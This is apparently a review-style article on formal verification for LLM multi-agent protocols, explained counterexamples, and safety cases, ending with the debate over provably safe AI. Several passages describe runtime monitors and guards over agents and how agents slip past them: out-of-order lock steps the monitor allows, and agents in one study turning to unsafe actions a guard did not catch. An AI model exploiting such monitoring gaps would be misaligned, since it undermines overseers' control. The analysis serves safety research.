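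Agents that work at the same time can block each other. Suppose one agent has locked a code repository and is waiting for the build server, while another has locked the build server and is waiting for the repository. Neither can continue. This deadlock happens only if each agent takes its first lock before the other takes its second, so ordinary tests may never trigger it.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use a model checker to find such faults and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to repair them:

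1. The language model reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the shared resources and the channels for messages.
2. It writes the steps for each agent in PlusCal, a language that resembles ordinary code. Decisions that an agent will make later appear as "either … or". A program translates the result into TLA+.
3. The model checker TLC explores every order of events and every decision, normally with at most three messages waiting in each channel.
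4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample and the current protocol, revises the steps, and TLC checks them again.
5. When the protocol passes, the tool copies each agent's steps into its prompt. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the protocol doesn't declare.

TLC checks that no deadlock can occur and that two agents never hold the same lock. It also checks that when all the agents have finished, no locks are held and no messages are unread.

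The researchers tried this on 48 tasks in areas such as software development, medicine and manufacturing. Thirty protocols (62.5%) passed on the first attempt, and the rest needed one to four repairs. Fourteen of the 16 easy tasks passed on the first attempt, but only four of the 16 hard ones did. All nine tasks that used locks and no messages also passed on the first attempt, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known solution.

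Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks and one with unread messages. The other eight had no counterexample to work from, because TLC timed out in five cases and the code had a syntax error in three. After a timeout, the language model simplified the protocol or allowed fewer waiting messages. Either change lets the check finish but can also remove behavior that the task needs. When Xia and colleagues later rechecked five of the hard tasks for up to five minutes each, a manufacturing task timed out even with the usual limit of three waiting messages. Its earlier pass therefore probably depended on a smaller message limit or a simpler model of the protocol.

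### A deadlock in writing a survey paper

In one of the hard tasks, seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers each write a section, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer checks the sections, and an editor assembles the paper. TLC found a deadlock in the first version of the protocol and returned a run of 97 steps.

The analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped, as its instructions required. But the reviewer had sent researcher D's section back for revision, so D asked the analyst for new figures and waited indefinitely for a reply. The reviewer was waiting for D's revised section, and the editor was waiting for the reviewer.

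As in the braking example, the end of the run is misleading. It shows three agents stuck, but all three followed reasonable instructions, and the analyst, whose instructions were faulty, has already stopped. The cause identified again depends on what may vary. An engineer can identify the analyst's stopping rule as a cause only by letting that rule vary. If only the reviewer's decision can vary, that decision looks like the cause, because accepting the section would have let D finish, even though asking for revisions is part of the reviewer's job.

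The language model changed the right rule, so the analyst now accepts requests in any order and stops only when every researcher has finished. A second repair corrected a similar rule for the reviewer, which had stopped after a fixed number of approvals. TLC then explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

Removing revisions altogether would also have prevented this deadlock and satisfied every property that TLC checked, so a person still has to check the repaired protocol against the task.

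### When agents depart from the protocol

To measure the effect of repair, Xia and colleagues compared protocols that had passed TLC with ones that had failed, using 15 tasks. They ran the agents 270 times, with the same monitor and up to two simulated faults per run. With the failed protocols, 31.1% of runs ended in deadlock or livelock (where agents keep acting without making progress), compared with 14.1% with the verified protocols. Average completion of the tasks' objectives rose from 72.6% to 82.1%.

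One of these tasks had the deadlock over the repository and the build server. With two simulated faults, agents using the failed protocol completed 70.8% of the objectives, while those using the verified one completed 100%. Neither version deadlocked in any of its nine runs, so removing that deadlock may not explain the difference.

Verified protocols can still fail because the agents don't have to follow them exactly. The monitor checks that the protocol declares each message and lock, but not that the agent uses it at the right step. If the protocol tells two agents to take the same two locks in the same order and one agent reverses them, the monitor allows it and deadlock becomes possible again. TLC also didn't check for livelock. Xia and colleagues left out liveness properties because some valid protocols can go on forever, such as when a reviewer keeps rejecting drafts.

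Another experiment compared four ways of running the agents on all 48 tasks, using GPT-5 mini:

| How the agents coordinate | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met |
|---|---|---|
| Verified steps in the prompts, with the monitor | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| Verified steps in the prompts, without checks on messages and locks | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| A mediator handles all messages and locks | 4.5% | 44.7% |
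| Agents talk in a shared chat | 32.6% | 29.3% |

Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to agents taking steps out of order, and suggest that the monitor could also track which step each agent has reached. But stricter control can keep agents from finishing their work. The mediator had the fewest deadlocks, yet it often left work unfinished because it couldn't adapt when a tool failed. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, their review of 38 studies. In one study, a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they turned to unsafe actions that the guard didn't stop. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding needs independent replication.

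Another option is to rule out deadlocks from the start. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a language in which a developer writes one workflow for the whole group of agents. A program then derives each agent's part so that the agents are guaranteed not to deadlock, which leaves no deadlocks to find or repair. The paper does not formally treat language-model calls that never return, and leaves this for future work.

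### Checking recorded runs

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a checker that records each tool call an agent makes, with its inputs and result, and tests this trace against rules such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation". After a run, the checker scores the agent by the rules it followed, giving some rules more weight than others. It can also check each call before the agent makes it, but it has to wait until the run ends to check rules with "eventually".

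On tasks with simple arithmetic tools, all seven language models tested did worst on checks of the order of steps, passing between 11% and 69% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on order. TraceFix's monitor would miss this kind of error. But each task had only one agent, so the results don't show how often such errors would cause a deadlock.

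When the tool blocked a violating call with a warning but let the agent insist, compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the other two. Three models complied least when the tool ended the run after repeated violations.

A recorded trace has details that a workflow graph lacks, so Elkoussy and Perez can require that every file name in an answer appear in the output of some tool. This catches answers that the agent gave from memory, but it doesn't prove that an answer is right. An agent that refuses to answer passes vacuously because it names no files.

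The drawback of checking traces is that they contain no evidence about runs that haven't happened, so the fault in the email workflow would stay hidden until a normal email arrived. Checking before deployment covers every run of the model, including rare orders of events, but not what happens when an agent departs from the model. An engineer could check the protocol before deployment and then check traces to see whether the agents follow it.

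### Does a repairing model need an explanation?

TraceFix gives the language model the run itself, without any causal analysis, and Xia and colleagues did not test whether an explanation would help. *Automated Repair of OpenID Connect Programs (Extended Version)* (2025), which repairs login software, takes a similar approach but adds the relevant extract from the specification.

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested how much detail the feedback needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. A solver checked each answer against the requirements, and the model had up to five chances to correct it.

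| Feedback on a wrong answer | Correct in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

The counterexample made a large difference, but it was a single state of the machine rather than a run. It also satisfied all the requirements, so it may have revealed part of the correct answer. Hall and Eiers did not test an explanation in words.

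*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports a similar result for regular expressions (patterns for matching text). Within four attempts, a language model solved 27 of 30 tasks when it received examples that its pattern had wrongly accepted or rejected, compared with seven when it was told only how many tests had failed. Each example was labelled with the type of mistake, which is already a small explanation, and the comparison did not include unlabelled examples.

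The choice of counterexample also affects how often repairs succeed. In *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026), three language models tried to repair 118 faulty programs. With the program and error message unchanged, replacing the counterexamples with ones from a specially trained generator raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 31.4% to 39.0%.

Some evidence suggests that explanations in words can also help. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) trained a language model to explain errors in mathematical proofs and gave its explanations to a second model, DeepSeek, which repaired 29% of the proofs. With explanations from the first model before this training, DeepSeek repaired only 4%. These errors came from a proof checker, not a violating run, and some explanations may have contained the correction.

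A wrong explanation can lead a language model to break a correct specification. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had language models review formal specifications and then rewrite them based on their own criticism. This broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct, compared with 1.3% when fixed rules and solver tests made the diagnosis instead. Part of the improvement may be because the second method also kept a rewrite only if it reduced the number of detected errors.

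These experiments support giving a language model a concrete failure instead of only a verdict. They don't show whether the analyses described earlier would improve repairs, because none of them gave a language model the same violating run with and without a causal explanation. If a model checker tests every repair, an explanation may matter less to the language model than to the person who approves the result. Someone who knows that the analyst stopped too early can tell that a protocol without revisions is the wrong repair, even though it passes the check.

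## What studies of engineers show about explained counterexamples

Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps its reader, and such experiments are rare. Of the 116 publications on counterexample explanation that Kaleeswaran and colleagues reviewed, 97 evaluated their method, but only six did so with a user study. Fifty-one evaluated effectiveness, at least 45 of them without a user study. In one of the six, Barbon and colleagues gave 17 developers original and shortened counterexamples, and the developers spent longer on the originals.

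The review recommends traces and tables for experts in formal methods, diagrams for engineers with some knowledge of the field, and ordinary language for everyone else. This advice is plausible, but it is based on the reviewers' judgement, not on tests. Some formats can also mislead. The team on one railway project considered animating its counterexamples but chose text, because a viewer who saw two trains on the same stretch of track might wrongly take that for the error.

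### A survey of engineers at Bosch

In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch and ran an experiment with 13 of them. The survey asked about inconsistent specifications, such as those where the requirements on a system's parts don't guarantee a requirement on the whole system. The table groups "slightly hard" answers with hard and "slightly easy" answers with easy.

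| Task | Hard | Neither | Easy | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding formal notation | 18 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Finding the inconsistent specifications | 30 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Understanding why they are inconsistent | 30 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Checking that requirements on the parts fit the whole | 24 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

More engineers had trouble finding and understanding a fault than reading the notation. Seven of the 11 self-described formal methods experts found it hard to understand why specifications were inconsistent. These difficulties remained even though 18 of the 41 engineers already used model checking to look for inconsistencies. One verification expert wrote that the key question is whether the model or the specification is wrong. A safety engineer warned that people often think they understand an LTL formula but use it wrongly.

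Most of the engineers still liked the idea of formal verification. Thirty-five thought it would at least probably make systems safer, and 34 thought formal methods were at least probably usable in real development. All of them had some experience with formal methods, though, so they may have been more favourable than their colleagues.

### Explaining a fault in a power-steering system

The experiment tested an explanation method that the researchers had developed themselves. It applies to systems made of components with contracts. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. When engineers divide a component into smaller ones, a model checker can test whether the contracts of the parts ensure the contract of the whole. The method has six steps:

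1. An engineer imports the design and rewrites its requirements as contracts.
2. A program turns the contracts into a model and an LTL formula.
3. A model checker tests the formula and returns a counterexample if the contracts don't fit together.
4. The program identifies the conflicting contracts, the components they belong to, and the states and variables that show the violation.
5. It describes the conflict in structured English and highlights the relevant parts of the trace.
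6. The engineer corrects the design or the requirements and repeats the check.

The experiment used a Bosch electronic power-steering system with a primary and a secondary channel, so that one could take over from the other. Each channel could be in master, slave or passive mode. The system guaranteed that the primary channel would always be the master and the secondary channel always the slave. The primary device had a weaker guarantee, which was that if it was the master with one torque-request signal off and another on, it would still be the master in the next state, with both signals off.

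The explanation gave these two guarantees in structured English and stated that they were inconsistent. It also reported that the primary channel was passive in the third state of the trace, when it should have been the master.

The explanation does not show how the primary channel could become passive, but a reader can work this out from the device's guarantee. The guarantee applies only when one of the signals is on and requires both to be off in the next state, so it places no limit on the state after that. The explanation shows where the violation occurred and which contracts were involved, but it doesn't test which change would have prevented the violation.

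### The before-and-after experiment

The 13 engineers first worked on an airbag system using the model checker's raw output, which was one long formula combining all the contracts, followed by a trace of four states. The researchers highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the formula, which the model checker doesn't do. The engineers then watched a video about the explanation method and, within 15 days of the first test, worked on the power-steering system with the explanation.

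| Result, out of 13 engineers | Raw output (airbag) | Explanation (power steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Identified all the inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the right reason | 4 | 11 |
| Suggested the right fix | 4 | 9 |
| Described the expected behaviour correctly | 4 | 7 |

For the raw output, the paper reports reasons and fixes only for the five engineers who identified at least some of the inconsistent specifications.

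The rows for the reason and the fix are the most informative. The explanation named the inconsistent components and specifications and stated the expected behaviour, so the engineers could copy those answers, though four still identified only some of the specifications. The engineers had to work out the fix themselves, and the number who got it right more than doubled.

The explanation may not have caused all of this improvement. The study had no control group, because the researchers did not expect to find the 30 to 40 suitable engineers they thought they needed. Everyone used the raw output first, so any benefit from practice would look like a benefit of the explanation. By the second test, the engineers had already answered almost the same questions and had seen the same introductory example twice.

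An easier second task is a less likely cause of the improvement. Eleven engineers said the airbag system was not difficult, but only five said this about the power steering. However, the engineers rated the systems, not the faults, and a complicated system can have a fault that is easy to spot. The highlighting in the raw output probably helped the engineers in the first test, which would have reduced the measured improvement. The researchers could have separated these effects better by giving half the engineers the explanation first and using each system with both kinds of output.

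The engineers also knew that the researchers had developed the method, which may have made their opinions of it more favourable. They answered anonymously to reduce this bias, which is less likely to have affected whether they found the right fix.

The experiment had 13 participants, all from one company, so the exact numbers may not hold for other engineers. All the participants knew something about formal methods, and only three called themselves novices. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about non-experts, the people the method is especially meant to help.

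Some engineers liked the explanation but did not want to use the method. Ten of the 12 who answered thought it was at least probably usable in real development. When asked about using it in their own projects, four had no opinion and five of the other nine were negative, including one who answered "possibly". Most of these five said that the method didn't fit their current tools and processes, a problem that a better explanation would not solve.

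### How people misread temporal formulas

An engineer who misunderstands the requirement can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct explanation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misread LTL. They began the project after a roboticist introducing LTL in a talk made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The table shows the share of wrong answers in three of their surveys.

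| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, even for researchers who had used LTL before. Four mistakes were especially revealing:

- leaving out "always", so that the formula applies only to the first state
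- thinking that "p until q" can hold even if q never happens
- thinking that p must become false when q becomes true
- treating "eventually" as if it referred to the first time something happens

Four researchers made the last mistake. One task was to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". A typical wrong answer was F (red ∧ X G ¬red), where ¬ means "not". This formula also allows the light to go on and off many times before it goes off for good.

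Students did better when they were given a specific run. They showed signs of a misconception in 82 of 728 answers (11%) about whether a run satisfied a formula. The questions were yes-or-no, so some correct answers may have been guesses. The formulas were also short, and all the students had taken the same course at one university.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people, most of them unfamiliar with formal methods, on signal temporal logic. Each participant saw 30 specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, they had to say whether every plan that met it would win, some plans that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it.

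On average, the participants were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have done slightly better. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher. Showing participants a formula, an indented English version or a decision tree made no significant difference. Replacing symbols with words may therefore do little to help readers work out what a requirement allows.

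The participants also tended to accept specifications, and were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the team to lose. In a real project, this mistake would mean approving a requirement that permits failure.

### Finding a wrong requirement from a run

These results suggest that a clear account of a run can help people notice a wrong requirement. Saha and colleagues tested their formulas for Virginia's driving code this way. Siu and colleagues did not show participants a losing plan, but seeing one might have changed many of the wrong answers.

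In the braking example, a run that ends safely violates the requirement to stop within two steps of every sighting. An explanation of that run might read, "The vehicle stopped three steps after the first sighting, one step too late, at distance 2 from the obstacle." An engineer who only wanted to prevent collisions would see that the vehicle's behavior was acceptable and the requirement was too strict.

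Explained counterexamples can help only if the check fails. If the engineer leaves out "always" and writes seen → F≤2 (v = 0), the formula applies only to the start state, where the detector has not yet taken a reading. Every run satisfies it, so there is no counterexample to explain. Greenman and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

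The engineer can still use the model checker to try to find a run that satisfies the formula but includes a collision. The checker could return the run with three misses, and a short description of that run would show that the formula is too weak.

### Confidence and correctness

An explanation could make engineers more confident without making them right more often. Siu and colleagues found that people were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants who knew formal methods were particularly likely to be overconfident, even though their answers were somewhat better. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor test of whether they have understood a requirement. However, the participants in this study were judging specifications rather than explained violations.

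In the Bosch experiment, all 13 engineers agreed at least somewhat that the explanation made them more confident that they understood the inconsistency. But only 11 gave the right reason for it, and only nine gave the right fix.

The raw output had a similar problem. Six engineers said it made them confident, but only four gave the right reason. The experiment therefore can't show whether the explanation made overconfidence worse. Kaleeswaran and colleagues asked one general question about confidence after each test. If they had asked how sure the engineers were of each answer, they could have compared confidence with correctness directly.

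The engineers also saw only one explanation, and it correctly identified the inconsistency, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one. This matters more when a language model writes the explanation, because the model can misdescribe the failure, as in some of the hardware cases discussed earlier. To test this, researchers could mix wrong explanations with correct ones and count how many of each the engineers accept.

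## Using an explained violation in a safety case

An engineer who has understood a violation and repaired the design still has to convince other people that the system is safe. The usual way is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A passed model check can be part of the evidence, but it shows only that a model satisfies a formula. Before accepting a claim about a real vehicle, an assessor needs reasons to believe four more things:

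- The requirement captures the hazard.
- The model covers everything the real system can do.
- The assumptions hold in use.
- The model checker is sound, meaning that it never passes a model that violates the formula.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) adds that a program can meet a correct specification and still act unsafely if it has wrong information about its surroundings or if an action's effect differs from the one in the model.

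### What a violation can test

An explained violation can show that a requirement is too strict, but finding one that is too weak takes the separate search for harmful runs described earlier.

Replaying the run can show that the model allows behavior the system cannot produce. A model that omits something the system can do is more dangerous, because the engineer may get no run to replay. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that nobody can certify that a model of an open, changing world is complete, because any formal description of that world is itself a model. This argument does not apply where people have set explicit bounds on both the world and what they want from the system.

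Violations are most useful for finding assumptions, because an explanation can identify the condition that would have prevented the violation. They are less useful for testing the model checker, because they can reveal its false alarms but not its false passes. Anyone can check a counterexample against the rules, so a false alarm caused by a bug in the tool is easy to expose, but a false pass produces no counterexample to check. To check a pass, the engineer can ask for a certificate, such as an inductive invariant, and verify it with a separate, simpler program.

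### Repairing the braking example

The run with the readings "missed, seen, missed, seen" exposed a problem in the controller, and the run with three misses exposed a problem in the detector.

The controller's problem is a design fault that a simple change removes. With the change, the controller keeps braking once the detector detects the obstacle, whatever the later readings are. The outcome then depends only on when the detector first detects the obstacle.

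| First sighting | States after (6, 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 | (5, 1), (5, 0) | stops at distance 5 |
| step 2 | (4, 2), (3, 1), (3, 0) | stops at distance 3 |
| step 3 | (4, 2), (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0) | stops at distance 1 |
| later or never | (4, 2), (2, 2), (0, 2) | collision |

The check of G (d > 0) still fails, but only one violation is left. To remove it, the engineer needs to require that the detector see the obstacle at least once in the first three readings. With this requirement as an assumption, the formula becomes F≤3 seen → G (d > 0), and the check passes. The vehicle can reach nine states under the assumption, none of which is a collision.

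The original controller needed a detector that never missed an obstacle at distance 3 or less. The repaired controller tolerates misses at close range if the detector saw the obstacle earlier, so the repair also weakens the requirement on the detector.

The new requirement depends on the starting state. If an obstacle first appears at distance 5, perhaps because a pedestrian steps into the road, the vehicle has to detect it within the first two readings. The safety case therefore has to state the starting distance and speed.

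The repair also introduces a new problem. After it, a vehicle that has stopped never moves again, which violates the requirement G (v = 0 → F (v > 0)). On an empty road, one false sighting would stop the vehicle for good, possibly in front of other traffic. Checking this model can't reveal the danger because the model always contains an obstacle. The engineer would have to add a rule for releasing the brakes, extend the model to include empty roads and other vehicles, and repeat the check.

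### The remaining risk

Suppose the detector misses the obstacle in 5% of readings. If misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.05³, or 0.000125. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector either sees or misses the obstacle throughout an approach, the chance is 0.05. The table compares the three controllers.

| Controller | Independent misses, four steps | Independent misses, no time limit | Fully correlated misses |
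|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.00725 | 1 | 0.05 |
| keeps its speed after a miss | 0.00024 | 0.00025 | 0.05 |
| keeps braking after a sighting | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.05 |

If misses are independent and there is no time limit, a collision is certain with the original controller, as explained earlier. Over four steps, the repair reduces the risk of collision by a factor of 58 if misses are independent, but does not change it if they are fully correlated.

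Real detectors are probably somewhere in between. Suppose fog blinds the detector completely on 1% of approaches, misses on the other 99% are independent, and the overall miss rate is still 5%. The collision risk for the repaired controller is then about 0.0101, roughly 80 times the risk when all misses are independent. An assessor who saw only the overall miss rate could not tell these cases apart.

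*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found a similar effect in simulations of one vehicle following another. More frequent detections reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

The evidence should therefore cover whole approaches rather than single images. *The missing link* (2021) likewise frames its safety argument for perception in terms of hazardous patterns of errors. For example, missing a nearby vehicle may be dangerous, while missing a distant one may not matter. In the braking example, the hazardous pattern is three misses at the start of an approach. To show with 95% confidence that this happens on at most 0.000125 of approaches, engineers would need about 24,000 independent approaches, with none showing this pattern. Estimating the miss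 rate for single images and cubing it takes far less data, but it assumes that the misses are independent, which is in doubt.

### Deriving requirements for larger systems

In a small model, an engineer can work out the requirement on the detector by hand. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this step for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. Their program leaves the network out of the model and lets its estimates take any value. It then works backwards from the error states and removes every estimate that could lead to one. The result is the weakest assumption, which accepts exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe.

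This assumption can refer to the aircraft's true position, which the system may not know during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also generated a version that uses only the network's estimates. For a model with 99 states, this version had seven states. For a model with 92,709 states, it had 301 and took 82 seconds to compute.

The program can also extract requirements for single images from the full assumption. For instance, if the aircraft is far to one side of the taxiway and turned sharply, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable. Two of these are wrong, but all three lead to the same steering command. The network's developers can therefore concentrate on the errors that matter. The company that provided the case study uses these results to help write requirements for the network.

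### Monitoring the assumption in use

Even thorough testing can't guarantee that an assumption will hold on every journey, so *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes turning the assumptions behind a proof into monitors that trigger a fail-safe action when an input violates one of those assumptions.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested such a monitor on a model of the taxiing system. The monitor used only the network's estimates and stopped the system before an unsafe estimate could take effect. Model checking confirmed that the aircraft stayed safe, but the probability that the monitor would intervene tended towards 1 as the journey got longer, though it rose much more slowly with a more accurate network. This kind of monitor improves safety but reduces availability, and the safety case also has to show that stopping is safe.

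The braking example is harder to monitor. A monitor between the detector and the controller could respond to a third miss by braking at (2, 2), and the vehicle would stop at distance 1. However, a detector also reports nothing when the road is empty, so this monitor would keep braking for no reason. The monitor needs other information, such as radar readings or a measure of visibility.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) monitor the conditions instead. Their method learns rules that link weather, road type, time of day and image quality to a detector's errors. Each rule has a typical example, such as a high-contrast daytime image of a city street in clear weather, so an assessor can see which situations it covers. The error rate for each group of conditions, with a margin for sampling error, becomes evidence in the safety case. During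 driving, the monitor uses the same rules to flag unreliable conditions. On their driving data, Salvi and colleagues report that this improved safety more than other monitors did, while keeping the system available. Because the rules are learned from past data, they may be wrong about conditions that were rare or absent in it.

A proof may depend on several assumptions. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) write the conditions for safety as a logical formula, estimate the probability that each assumption holds, and combine the estimates according to the formula. For example, if safety requires two assumptions that hold with probabilities 0.99 and 0.98, the probability that both hold is at least 0.97, even if their failures are related.

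### The record an assessor should find

An assessor should be able to trace each violation from the original run to the evidence that the team has dealt with it. This is what the record could look like for the two braking violations:

| Item | First violation | Second violation |
|---|---|---|
| Run | missed, seen, missed, seen; collision at speed 1 | missed, missed, missed; collision at speed 2 |
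| Explanation | the controller sped up at (3, 1) after one miss | no sighting before the last point at which braking could help |
| Classification | design fault | missing assumption |
| Change | keep braking after the first sighting | require at least one sighting in the first three readings |
| Re-check | the same readings now end at (3, 0), but the requirement still fails | the requirement holds under the assumption |
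| Runtime monitor | none for this fault | visibility and a second sensor |

The record should also give the versions of the model, formula and tool, and list which parts of the system could vary in the explanation, because an assessor needs this information to repeat the analysis.

The other two classifications are an error in the requirement and an error in the model. If the vehicle stopped safely but took one step too long, the requirement may be wrong, and the people responsible for the hazard analysis should approve a new one. If the real detector can't produce the readings in the counterexample, the model is wrong, and the record needs evidence that the detector can't produce them. Model errors deserve the closest scrutiny because an engineer under pressure may be tempted to classify an inconvenient run as one.

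Software can help find a faulty assumption. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) gives the example of a wind turbine that overrides a command from the wind park by adjusting its blades because of local conditions. The paper's program uses a solver to find which of the turbine's assumptions conflict with the park's expectations. It removes these assumptions one at a time until no conflict remains, and the removed assumptions form the explanation. It chooses which assumption to remove by a simple ranking, so other explanations may exist.

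According to Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, in *Safety Case Maintenance*, the automotive standards ISO 26262 and UL 4600 also require engineers to identify which parts of the safety case a change affects and then update them. UL 4600 applies this to changes in the operating environment as well as the design. Neither standard specifies which techniques to use, and in practice engineers do the work by hand.

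In the braking example, retraining the detector would leave the proof intact, but the team would have to collect new evidence for the assumption. Changing the controller would affect the proof, the assumption and the monitor.

Cârlan and colleagues reviewed 26 methods for automating this work, published between 2000 and 2020. Most flag more of the safety case than a change affects. Several use formal verification and can find claims that need another check. But if new evidence contradicts a claim, as a counterexample would, these methods don't trace the effect through the rest of the argument. The review predates ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

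### When to stop looking for violations

The team can exclude the violations it has already explained and run the model checker again to look for another. The search can stop when a complete check finds none. This is a better way to decide when to stop than counting the runs examined, because one fault can produce infinitely many runs. In the repaired braking example, the check finds no more violations after the team excludes one pattern, three misses at the start.

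If the check is bounded or times out, the safety case should give the bound and explain why longer runs are safe or how the team tested them. If the requirement limits the probability of a violation, the search can stop once the checker has shown that the total probability of the remaining violations is within the limit.

These rules apply only to the model. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* notes that a model may not stay adequate, so monitoring and field tests have to continue after release. If the vehicle has a near miss that the model doesn't allow, the team should reopen the analysis even if every formal check has passed.

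### How far proofs can support AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this kind of argument for much more powerful AI systems. Each system would have three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof can be absolute, or it can put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

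They argue that tests alone can't provide this level of assurance, because testers may miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Conditions can also change after testing. A safety record from a million miles of driving may no longer be a good guide if people start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars. They cite bridges as a precedent for relying on theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but after engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

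In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that any guarantee about the physical world will be only as good as a rough model of it. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this didn't prove that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

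Dickson considers the most serious AI threats even harder to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating whole human bodies, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Someone who receives a proof about a machine may also have no practical way to confirm that it applies to the machine they have. Dickson still expects formal verification to make autonomous cars safer, but not to prove that they will never crash.

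Some people have replied that this criticism misrepresents the proposal. Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can include probabilities. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model only has to include everything that could happen and doesn't have to be exact. For instance, a model might predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Ammann also recommends a monitor that switches to a more cautious controller when observations don't match the model.

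A commenter on Ammann's reply doubts that anyone could build a model that covers everything and is still precise enough to prove something useful. The commenter also supports monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This second objection is weak because the proof shows that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, and the monitor checks whether they do.

The first objection is more serious, and the braking example supports it on a small scale. The requirement fails when the model allows any detector reading, so the proof needs an assumption about the detector. Engineers can test that assumption on thousands of approaches, but it is much less clear how anyone would test an equivalent assumption about the effects of a new virus or a chatbot's answers.

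Much therefore depends on how narrow the claim is. Dickson also criticizes Steve Omohundro's work with Max Tegmark, and Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter agreed that this could work for a program's own behaviour, but not for its effects on everything else, because a series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, and no specification can list every such possibility. *When the World Is the Test Suite* similarly describes small, stable requirements, such as speed limits and boundaries on where a robot may go, as easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction.

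*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area and notes that the guarantees could cover only some parts of a system. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other AI safety work.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with modelling and specification before it became superintelligent. AI has become much better at proofs. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) reports that the success rate for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds a programme initially led by Dalrymple, said in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that it no longer needed to train specialized AI for this work.

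Evidence on how well language models write formal specifications is more mixed. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language, although the temporal-logic studies described earlier had better results.

The British programme has also changed its aims and now concentrates on tools for formal verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann, who now directs it, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely. Dickson expected proofs to work best for software, but the reasons given for the change were the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, not a failure to model the physical world.

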